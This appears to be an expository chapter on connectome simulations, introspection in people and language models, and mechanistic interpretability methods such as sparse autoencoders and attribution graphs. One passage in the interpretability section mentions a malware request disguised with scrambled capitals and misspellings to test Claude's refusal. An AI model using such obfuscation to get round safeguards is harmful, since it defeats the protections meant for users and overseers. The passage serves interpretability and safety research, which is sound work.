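The roundworm has 302 neurons, fewer than a tenth as many as the chip has transistors, yet biologists still can't explain the worm from the wiring diagram published in 1986. This is partly because the diagram, unlike the record of the chip, is incomplete at the level that matters. Recent recordings show that the connections alone do not predict well how activity spreads through the worm's nervous system, because neurons also influence one another by releasing chemicals outside their synapses.

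That made it doubtful that a connectome could predict much in a larger animal. But Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model of about 127,400 neurons from the fruit fly's wiring and got surprisingly good predictions. Each model neuron has a voltage that rises or falls when signals arrive and otherwise drifts back to its resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The strength of a connection is proportional to its number of synapses, and whether it excites or inhibits depends on the chemical the neuron is thought to release. The team adjusted only the effect of a single synapse and took the other settings from earlier work.

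Switching on the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube, in every simulation. Shuffling the connection strengths at random reduced this to one simulation in a hundred, so the result depends on the wiring.

They then compared the model with living flies whose neurons they could switch on with light. The model predicted that 11 of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis. Of those 11, 10 did, and 4 of the other 95 also did. The model was right about 101 types, but predicting "no" for every type would have been right about 92. Across all 164 predictions that the team could check, 91% agreed with the experiments. Excluding the 106 predictions above, for which "no" was usually the right answer, the figure was 84%.

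One of the model's correct predictions was new to biologists. The model predicted that a little-understood class of taste neurons, which earlier work had linked to an attraction to weak salt, would make flies less willing to feed. Experiments confirmed this, and also that these neurons, unlike those for bitter tastes, would not stop a fly from accepting very strong sugar.

The model's failures are just as informative. Its neurons don't fire until something activates them, so inhibiting an inactive neuron has no effect. The model therefore missed the effect of a cell type called Phantom, which probably encourages feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. It was also wrong about a type called Usnea, which seems to rely on signalling chemicals that the model leaves out.

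Lappalainen and colleagues instead filled in the missing detail by training their model of the fly's visual system. They adjusted its 734 unknown numbers, using the methods that train artificial neural networks, until the model could detect motion in video clips. The training used no recordings from real neurons. They trained 50 models this way and compared their predictions with 26 earlier studies. Taken together, the models correctly predicted whether a neuron prefers light or dark for all 32 cell types where the answer was known. They also correctly predicted which cells detect motion and which directions those cells respond to.

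Both the wiring and the training on motion improved the predictions. Models with the right wiring but random settings predicted responses to light and dark well, but responses to direction poorly. Models that were trained on motion but given only which types of cell connect to which predicted activity poorly. The wiring and the task together still didn't determine how every cell would respond. In some of the 50 models, one cell responded to upward motion, as it does in real flies, while in others it responded to downward motion or to no particular direction. The models that matched real flies were slightly better at the task on average.

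The team also tested how coarse their description could be. Merging the four subtypes of each motion-detecting cell did not make the predictions worse. Merging all 64 types into three groups, according to whether they excite other cells, inhibit them or do both, made the predictions as bad as those from models with random settings. The description therefore needs more than three types of neuron to predict well, but not all 64.

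Here a model also led to an explanation a person can follow. A motion-detecting cell receives fast excitation from one place and slower inhibition from a neighbouring place. When an edge moves one way, the excitation gets through before the inhibition arrives. When it moves the other way, the two coincide and cancel. But the researchers knew from the start that this circuit detects motion, whereas nobody could similarly tell the neuroscientist what most of the man's brain is for. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, expects it to become normal for scientists to know much more about a nervous system's structure than about its function. He used the fly's wiring to predict that six further cell types help it see shapes, which experiments can now test.

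Since then, wiring maps have grown and simulations have become easier to run. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* maps the wiring of a fly's brain and nerve cord together, and finds that the neurons controlling each body part respond mainly to sensors in that part. *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a connectome of 166,700 neurons onto a single chip, so storing and running the connectome is no longer the obstacle for an animal of this size. The review *Connectomes* cautions that such a simulation is "a twin of the wiring" run under assumed rules, not a twin of the living brain.

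Public claims have gone further than the evidence. In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems said it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the published brain model was based on the one by Shiu and colleagues, and the company had not released the new part, the link to the body. In September, people online used another fly connectome to make virtual flies play video games. Mineault (2026) examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and found that most did not show a full loop from sensing to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration had said that it was trained on a single track and failed on others because it made little use of what the fly saw.

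## What people and language models can report of their own states

The neuroscientist could much more easily ask the man whether he speaks Portuguese. The man can answer in a second, although he couldn't describe any of his synapses.

People seem to know some things about themselves that outsiders can't easily find out. Breuer's theorem and the counting argument rule out a complete record of oneself, so this knowledge must be partial. Since the 1970s, psychologists have been testing whether it is accurate about the part it covers or just a plausible story. AI researchers now run similar tests on language models, with the advantage that they can change a model's internal state and see whether its reports change too.

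### What a monitoring component can learn

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, argue that adding a part that monitors the others cannot give a system a complete picture of itself.

The model divides a finite world into a system and its surroundings, which interact only by exchanging bits across a boundary. The boundary carries far fewer bits than either side contains, so most of what happens on each side stays hidden from the other. The same kind of boundary can exist inside a system, between a monitor and the component it tracks.

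To get information from the bits, a system needs a standard to compare them with, as someone measuring a table needs a ruler. The paper calls a physical standard of this kind a quantum reference frame. This section uses the term "reader" instead. A reader has to encode how the bits it reads relate to one another, so it consists of more bits than it reads, unless it reads very few.

According to the theorem, a system can't use a reader to determine how many bits that reader consists of, how many boundary bits it reads, or what output it would give for every possible input. The system can't determine these things about its other readers either, and one component can't determine them about another.

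A reader made of 30 bits that can read only 10 has access to too few bits to count its own parts. A monitor of a different component receives only what crosses the boundary between them, so by Moore's theorem it can never determine with certainty which machine it is monitoring.

Fields and colleagues apply this to a neural network with a controller that switches it between training and normal use. Engineers could add a part that signals each switch, which would be useful to someone outside. But the signal wouldn't give the controller access to the network's weights, the function the network computes, or even the controller's own switching rule. A second part could monitor the first, but the second part's own workings would still be unmonitored.

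They conclude that self-models can only be rules of thumb, which a system can't fully test by observing itself, and that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory". To confabulate is to make up an explanation while sincerely believing it. That conclusion goes further than the theorem. A car's fuel gauge carries no information about how the engine or the gauge itself works, but it can still show the fuel level correctly.

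The theorem also limits only what a system can learn by observation. Whoever designs a monitor can build in facts about the component it watches, just as a designer can guarantee that the one-bit observer starts at 0. Fields and colleagues argue that even a copy of the component's program wouldn't help in general, because Rice's theorem shows that no general method can work out what a program computes from its code. But Rice's theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory, and someone could test a small enough component by trying every input in every state.

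A self-model therefore has to be selective, and what it should include depends on its use. Someone reaching for a cup needs to know where her hand is, but not which muscle fibres are contracting.

### The reasons people give for their choices

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their own behaviour. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. They explained their choices by the knit or the workmanship. Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

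In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across all the word pairs, memorising them raised the rate of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students explained their answers by saying things like "Tide is the best-known brand" or that their mothers used it.

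Nisbett and Wilson thought that people answer such questions by consulting shared theories about why anyone would behave that way. As evidence, they noted that outsiders who had only read a description of an experiment tended to guess the same reasons the participants gave. If Nisbett and Wilson were right, the participants knew no more about the causes of their behaviour than a stranger could guess.

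Critics replied that the test was unfair. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that a participant who experiences only one version of an experiment cannot know what she would have done in another. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report what they are attending to while they think aloud, but do much worse when asked later why they did something. Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested in 2014 that position may not have directly caused the shoppers' choices. Shoppers who worked from left to right and slightly preferred whatever they had handled last would have been right to deny that they chose by position.

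More recently, Adam Morris and colleagues had people make many choices between options with several features. The researchers compared how much each feature had affected the choices with how much people said it had. People's reports were fairly accurate.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in about 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% if we include those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Some people cited features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, which can't have been why they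 chose the other one.

The team later got similar results with shoppers tasting jam and tea, who noticed no more than a third of the swaps. In a survey on moral questions, researchers secretly reversed some answers, and 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal.

These experiments don't show that people never know their reasons. Someone who misses a swap may just have forgotten a face she saw for a few seconds and didn't much care about. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the task, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had decided. For those choices, detection rose from 33% to 80%. So people can sincerely give reasons that played no part in a choice, but how often they do depends on what they are asked, when, and how carefully. The man's claim to speak Portuguese is much more reliable, because he is reporting an ability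 he has used many times, without trying to explain its cause.

### How much of an activation fits into a word

A language model also has far more going on inside it than it can say. It writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If its vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, or 2¹⁷, each token carries at most 17 bits. Suppose that one layer's activations at one position consist of 12,288 numbers of 16 bits each. That is 196,608 bits, so writing them all out would take at least

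196,608 / 17 ≈ 11,566 tokens,

or about 9,000 words of English. Meanwhile, each new token the model wrote would produce another 196,608 bits in the same layer. Like Tristram Shandy, the model would fall further behind as it went along, and by the end it would have 2.3 billion new bits to describe.

But there is much less to report than these figures suggest. The weights and the text so far determine the activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. A prompt of 100 tokens carries at most 1,700 bits, so prompts of that length can put the layer into at most 2¹⁷⁰⁰ states, however many bits each state takes to store. Engineers can also often round activations to 8 bits with little effect on what the model writes.

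Answering most questions takes only a tiny part of what remains. Whether the model is about to name football or tennis is one bit, which fits in a single word. A short report can therefore be accurate and useful, as long as the relevant information reaches the part of the model that produces the words.

### Whether a model knows more than its observers

A correct self-description doesn't show introspection, since a model might have learned to call itself a language model from its training data. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares the problem to hunger, which you can feel in yourself but other people have to infer from your expression or from what you tell them. Philosophers call this advantage privileged access. Researchers can test for it in a model by checking whether the model does better than an outsider with the same public evidence, much as Nisbett and Wilson compared participants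 with people who had only read about the experiment.

Binder and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, for example whether its answer to a question would begin with a vowel. They trained a second model to make the same predictions from records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it used something the records didn't contain. But models struggled to predict their behaviour on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story.

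Less impressive explanations are possible. The first model could have worked out its answer to the hypothetical question and then checked how that answer began. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, also found that models predict other models better the more similar they are, so the first model may predict itself best because it is most similar to itself.

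Their study used 21 openly available models and gave them no special training. A model's knowledge of grammar shows up in the probabilities it assigns to sentences, so the researchers compared those probabilities with the model's answers when asked whether a sentence was grammatical. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

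Models also fail to report their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose each token. A model that has just written a "crazy" sentence usually reports a high temperature, whatever the real setting is. Another model that reads the same sentence can guess the temperature just as accurately.

Some tests that appear to require inside information can be passed without it. Earlier researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to the activations they produced in a model, and found that the model could learn to predict the groups from examples. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, trained simple classifiers on the same sentences without access to those activations, and the classifiers did as well as the model or better. When Singh and colleagues chose groups that matched nothing recognisable in the sentences, the model's accuracy fell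 almost to the level of always guessing the larger group.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

A more direct test is to put a known state into a model and see whether the model reports it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes such experiments on Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic first published the experiments in October 2025.

Lindsey found the pattern for a concept such as dust by recording a model's activations when a prompt asked about dust, then subtracting the average for other words. He told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations and asked whether it detected one. On some trials he added the dust pattern to one layer while the model processed the question and wrote its answer. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered yes before mentioning the concept, named it correctly and wrote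 coherently.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. With no injection, neither they nor the other released Claude models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials. Injecting the same patterns before unrelated questions didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes, so the injections weren't just making it agree with everything.

The ability was fragile. If the injection was too weak, the model reported detecting nothing, and if it was too strong, its output rambled about the concept or made no sense. When researchers asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, its answers suggested awareness of the injection in 2 of 50 trials. Models that had finished only the first stage of training, on raw text, did no better than chance.

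Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with the swapped photographs. He made the model answer a question with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. It usually said the word was an accident. But if he injected the bread pattern into the model's activations at a point before the answer, it often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for saying it. So the model's judgement about whether it meant to say something depends partly on its earlier internal state, but it can still invent the explanation it gives.

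Other researchers have since found similar effects in open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two of the largest. The ranges in the table run from the least successful layer to the most successful, and exclude incoherent responses.

| Model | Detected an injection | Also named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
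| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen named a specific but incorrect concept, the concept was "apple" about three-quarters of the time, and Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple". If the models were detecting part of the concept itself, their wrong guesses should have resembled it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

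The results also depend on the questions asked. With one setting that produced many detections, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as if it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. In that layer, it said yes more often when asked the real question, whether it had received an injection itself. But in many other layers, it was just as likely to say that a different model had received one. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving Llama-70B a document about introspection cut its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, whereas a similar document improved the results for a smaller Qwen model.

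Singh and colleagues asked whether models detect the injection itself or only notice that something is odd. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could tell injected trials from normal ones, but they also reported injections on many of the prompt-only trials. When the researchers added a separate answer for those trials, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

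An alarm that goes off whenever activations are unusually large could pass Lindsey's test. It would respond to the model's internal state without representing that state as the model's own. Singh and colleagues hold that introspection in the strong sense requires such a representation. Lindsey also lists this as a condition but says his experiments support it only indirectly.

Some later evidence is more favourable. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), the effect persists when researchers remove the injection before asking about it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports an injection and the location it reports. The paper argues that the model processes information about its own state before answering, rather than simply translating that state into words.

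### Training models to report their own workings

Models can also learn to report states they couldn't report before. In 2025 Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to describe what their internal features respond to and how changes to their activations would affect their output. A model usually explained itself better than another model could, even a more capable one.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) obtained accurate reports from a model without training it to give them. They trained it to make choices for 100 fictional characters, and randomly picked how much each character cared about five features. One character, Gregor Samsa, was choosing a washing machine. The training examples showed which machine he would choose, but not how much he cared about noise or price.

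The researchers then asked the model, in a separate conversation, how much weight the character gave to each feature. After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by the model's choices already matched the intended weights well, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. But the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. After 3,000 steps, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83.

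Meanwhile, the preferences had moved to earlier layers of the model. The researchers suspect that a model can report information only if it is present early enough for later layers to put it into words. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a smaller model that had never learned to report its preferences. Its reports became much more accurate.

They could also tell which models gave accurate reports without reading the reports. In those models, the parts that mattered for choosing overlapped much more with the parts that mattered for reporting than in the others. This overlap is better evidence of introspection than accuracy alone, because it suggests that the choices and the reports have a common cause.

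The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) covers *Looking Inward*, Li's experiments and the studies of temperature. It concludes that models can have privileged access in certain tasks under favourable conditions, but that this access is neither universal nor reliable.

### The part of a state that a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why some of a model's internal information reaches its reports and most doesn't. Working at Anthropic, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they looked for activation patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. They averaged the effect over a thousand texts to find patterns that make a word available without necessarily forcing the model to say it.

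Only about 25 of these patterns are noticeably active at once, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. If each pattern stood for one token from a vocabulary of 131,072, listing 25 of them would take at most 425 bits, compared with 196,608 bits in the earlier example.

This small part has a large effect on the model's reports. When the researchers prompted the model to think of a sport, its answer was soccer, and when they swapped the soccer pattern for the rugby one, its answer changed to rugby. They then split the full representation of each concept into the part made up of these word patterns, which was 6% or 7% of the total, and the rest. Swapping the small part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

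The model also uses these patterns when it reasons without writing out the steps. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it outputs 8 without mentioning spiders. After the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the ant pattern, its answer changed to 6.

Other abilities don't depend on these patterns. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for Spanish with the one for French. The model then said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines of text at the right length, but the number of characters appeared among these patterns only when the researchers asked for it.

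The model therefore has information that it uses but doesn't report, much as people can catch a ball without being able to say how they judged its path. Asking the model about this information can bring some of it into the part it can report. The method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it may miss others that the model could put into words.

### What accurate reports can support

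An unreliable report can be useful if its error rates are known. Suppose somebody tampers with 10 out of 1,000 conversations, and a model correctly reports 20% of them. It will catch two and miss eight, so the lack of a report is very weak evidence that a conversation wasn't tampered with. If the model never raises a false alarm, its two warnings are trustworthy. But if it raises one in just 1% of normal conversations, it will give about ten false warnings along with the two correct ones. Lindsey's 100 trials can't distinguish these cases, because a model with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise none in 100 trials more than a third of the time.

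Reliable reports of one kind of state also don't guarantee reliable reports of others. A model that correctly reports how it chooses washing machines could be wrong about all its other states. In some of Lindsey's trials, Claude correctly named the injected concept and also described an emotional reaction to it. Lindsey could check the first claim because he had injected the concept, but he couldn't check the second with this experiment.

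An accurate report shows at most that a person or model has put information about an internal state into words. A computer does this when it warns that its disk is full, and so does the robot whose memory lists which bulbs are lit. Language models have also learned from huge amounts of text in which people describe their experiences, so they could produce convincing descriptions of feelings whether or not they had any.

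Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models they studied have experiences. They compare the reportable patterns to the global workspace. In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it is made available to many processes in the brain at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) examine the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and their questions led Anthropic to add to its findings before publication. Someone who thinks consciousness is just this kind of availability could count the findings as evidence that models have some consciousness, but someone who agrees with Searle that the right organisation isn't enough for consciousness would not, however accurate the models' reports became.

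A lack of reports doesn't settle the question either. Lindsey points out that people who can't speak or write can presumably still introspect, and presumably they can still have experiences too.

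## Reading an AI system whose every number is available

Researchers who don't trust a model's account of itself can look at the numbers that produced it. Anyone with access to the computer's memory can read every weight and activation in a neural network. Nobody can do this with a brain. Studying a network therefore shows how much of the difficulty of understanding a complex system remains when its full state can be measured.

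### Perfect access

An engineer with her own copy of a language model can read its weights without changing them, so she avoids the neuroscientist's problem of disturbing what she measures. She can record every activation while the model answers a question, then ask the question again. If she fixes the model's random choices and the order of the computer's arithmetic, the second run will match the first exactly. She can also set a single activation to zero, see how the answer changes, restore the activation and try another. The neuroscientist can't return the man's brain to its state at noon and rerun the afternoon with one nerve cell silenced.

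The theorems about embedded observers don't limit the engineer either. Breuer's theorem doesn't apply to her because she is separate from the model. She can also keep her predictions out of the model's input, so the model can't use them to do the opposite.

Storage is easy too. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral announced in October 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters, or weights, according to Mistral (2026). The model is open-weight, meaning that other people can get the weights and run them on their own machines. If each weight takes 16 bits, the total is

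1.05 × 10¹² × 16 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ bits,

or 2.1 terabytes. A single 30-terabyte disk could hold 14 copies. But a person who took in 10 bits a second without a break would need about 53,000 years to read one. The model uses only 52 billion of its weights for any one token, but reading even those would take 2,600 years, and the next token may need different ones.

So the engineer holds the model's full state at the level of weights and activations. She can predict what it will do by running a copy, but only for one prompt at a time. There are far too many possible prompts to try them all, so she can't find out that way whether the model would ever help someone write malware. And as the simulated microprocessor showed, she can have an exact copy that gives the right output and still not understand how it works.

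The observer needs a coarse-grained description of the model that is short enough to follow and accurate enough to predict its behavior. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such descriptions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the field's aim as understanding the computational mechanisms behind what neural networks can do.

### More concepts than neurons

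The engineer could start with single neurons, the units that each compute one activation. Most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, so the engineer can't simply label one "dogs" and another "rain" and read off what the model is processing.

The usual explanation is superposition. A network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons in a distinctive pattern. Even two neurons can represent three concepts this way.

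| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 |
| Rain | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Music | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To test for a concept, a later part of the network multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in that concept's row and adds the results. If a text is about rain, the activations are −0.5 and 0.87, so the test for rain gives 1 and the tests for dogs and music each give −0.5. If a text is about dogs and rain, the two patterns add up to activations of 0.5 and 0.87, so the tests for dogs and rain each give 0.5 and the test for music gives −1. In both cases, only the concepts present in the text give positive results.

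The scheme fails if all three concepts occur together, because their patterns cancel and leave both neurons at 0, just as if no concept were present. The counting limit therefore still applies to superposition. Superposition lets a model represent more concepts, but some combinations can no longer be told apart. This is a worthwhile tradeoff if most texts involve only a few of the concepts a model can represent.

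Each row of the table is a direction in a space with one dimension per neuron. These three directions overlap because a two-dimensional space can fit only two directions at right angles. A layer with thousands of neurons can fit far more directions than it has neurons, with very little overlap between any two. Researchers use the word "features" for the concepts that such directions represent. The engineer can see the activations, but she doesn't have the table, so she has to work out both the directions and what they stand for.

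### Separating the features

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to recover the directions. It turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. If x is the list of activations, the feature strengths f and the rebuilt activations x̂ are

f = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Vf + c,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make

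‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

as small as possible. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many features at once. The number λ, which the researchers choose, sets how much accuracy they will give up for a shorter description.

Nothing in the training refers to dogs or rain, so researchers find out what a feature means by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for what those texts have in common. By mid-2024, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters.

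The features are often recognisable, but they depend on the autoencoder as well as on the model. The same review lists several known failures. Some features never become active, some duplicate others, and retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can produce different features. If two autoencoders describe the same activations about equally well using different features, the engineer can't treat either set as the definitive list of what the model represents.

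The size of the list also matters. Anthropic researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and features became more specific as the researchers allowed more of them. A related fault produces features such as "US cities except New York and Los Angeles", because narrower features already cover those two cities. Someone who wants to know whether the model is about to say "during" has to group the features by hand, which again means choosing a level of description.

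### Tracing one answer

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features affect one another on a single prompt. They are meant to show how the model got from a question to an answer, which a list of active features doesn't show.

Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the layers of neurons. Each of its features takes the model's activations at one layer as input and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Replacing the neurons with these features gives a replacement model, which does roughly what the original does in units people can often interpret.

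For a given prompt, the researchers then add whatever corrections are needed to make the replacement model's numbers match the original's exactly, and they hold its attention fixed at the pattern the original used. After that, the effects of features on one another simply add up. The effect of feature s on feature t is

A = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t).

If a feature for Texas has an activity of 2, and its connection to a feature that makes the model say "Austin" has a weight of 0.3, the Texas feature contributes 0.6. The sum of all the contributions determines how active the "Austin" feature is. A full graph can contain millions of these connections even for a short prompt, so a program removes the ones that matter least to the answer.

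Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered Austin. It might have gone from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The graph contained both a path through features for Texas and a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

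The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers had to check it against the original. They suppressed the features for Texas in Claude and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Claude itself used an intermediate step.

When Claude was asked to add 36 and 59, the graph had one path for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit, which together gave 95. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had kept the approximate size but computed the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but Claude answered 91. The two-path account explains much of what happens but doesn't predict every result.

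### What the graphs leave unexplained

The replacement model doesn't reproduce everything in the original. Ameisen and colleagues measured the gap in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in a small 18-layer model they used for development.

| Measure | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest version | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active on each token | 88 | 235 |
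| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Even this shortened description would take a person a long time to read. Naming 235 features out of 30 million takes nearly 6,000 bits, so reading the names for a single token would take about ten minutes, not counting the time needed to learn how strong each feature was or what it did.

Errors also build up from layer to layer. Without corrections, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it left out prompts where the original's prediction was wrong or very confident.

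In the graphs, error nodes represent whatever the features fail to reproduce. They affect other nodes but are themselves unexplained. In one graph that the researchers present as representative, 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back through features to the words of the prompt, and the other 39% started from error nodes. A measure that gives partial credit put the explained share at 80%.

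Making a graph readable loses more. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 87% on the lenient measure. The score fell to 70% when the graph was cut to 55 nodes, and to 58% at 27 nodes. Published diagrams are even simpler.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the share is hard to quantify, and that even in the successful cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

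The method fails more often on some prompts than on others. It takes the model's attention as given, so it can't explain answers that depend on where the model attends. Claude was asked which year the Second World War ended, with the options labelled A, B and C, and correctly answered B. The graph showed little more than that Claude said "B" because it had attended to the option labelled B. It didn't show how Claude recognised 1945 as the right year. In another case, someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters and misspellings. Claude refused, but nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had led to the refusal. People worried about safety would particularly like to understand unusual prompts like this.

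The replacement model could also produce the right numbers in the wrong way. Given a prompt about Copenhagen, a simpler kind of transcoder showed a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, each strengthening the next. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features at the first layer. This is much easier to read, but less accurate if Claude builds up the signal in stages. To test whether the replacement behaves like the original, the researchers changed features in both. The effects were similar one layer later but differed greatly over more layers.

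### Progress since 2025

These figures come from a model that Anthropic released in October 2024, and the tools have spread and improved since. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* made attribution graphs available for popular open-weight models, though it says the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps. That July, Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* extended the graphs to attention by breaking it down into contributions from pairs of features.

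Some researchers now try to make networks easier to read by training models in which most of the weights are zero, or in which few features are active at once, so that there are fewer connections to follow. Others look only for particular kinds of information, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the word patterns that affect what Claude can report.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, which covers the field up to November 2026, says people are still building increasingly powerful systems without fully understanding how they work. It lists incompleteness and scaling to larger models among the open problems, and says it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss.

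### The smallest circuit

Better tools might shrink the unexplained remainder, but some questions researchers ask about networks are hard for mathematical reasons, even with perfect access.

One such question is which part of a network does a particular job. Researchers call such a part a circuit. A set of neurons is a sufficient circuit for an input if the network gives the same output when all the other neurons are switched off. The whole network is always a sufficient circuit, so the question is whether, for a given network, input and limit u, there is one with at most u neurons.

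Checking a proposed circuit takes a single run, but finding one is harder. A program can remove neurons one at a time and restore any whose removal changes the output, but this can miss small circuits. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the score for an answer and another subtracts 5. Removing either one changes the output, so the program keeps both, even though removing them together would change nothing. To be sure of finding the smallest circuit, a program might have to try combinations of neurons, which soon become too numerous to search, as combinations of brain cells do.

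Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that many versions of the circuit discovery problem are NP-hard. Nobody knows a fast method that always solves an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The difficulty remains when the network has fewer layers. It also remains when an answer close to the best one is enough, under several standard definitions of "close".

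The problem gets harder if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, because for each candidate circuit, a program also has to search for an input on which it fails. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why researchers sometimes find a circuit that matches the network on their examples but not on other inputs.

Some easier questions can be answered quickly. One is how to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is sufficient and contains at least one neuron it can't do without, though it may also contain neurons that do nothing useful. Suppose the neurons are switched off one by one, in any order. The output is right at the start and wrong once every neuron is off, so at some point switching off a single neuron must turn a right output into a wrong one. The neurons still on just before that point form a quasi-minimal circuit. A program can find such a point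 by testing the middle of the list, keeping a half that starts right and ends wrong, and repeating. For a million neurons, this takes about 20 runs.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops automated methods that come with guarantees, and it distinguishes four grades of minimal circuit. With the weakest grade, quasi-minimal, the engineer knows one neuron that matters, but the circuit may be much bigger than necessary. The strongest grade requires the smallest possible circuit.

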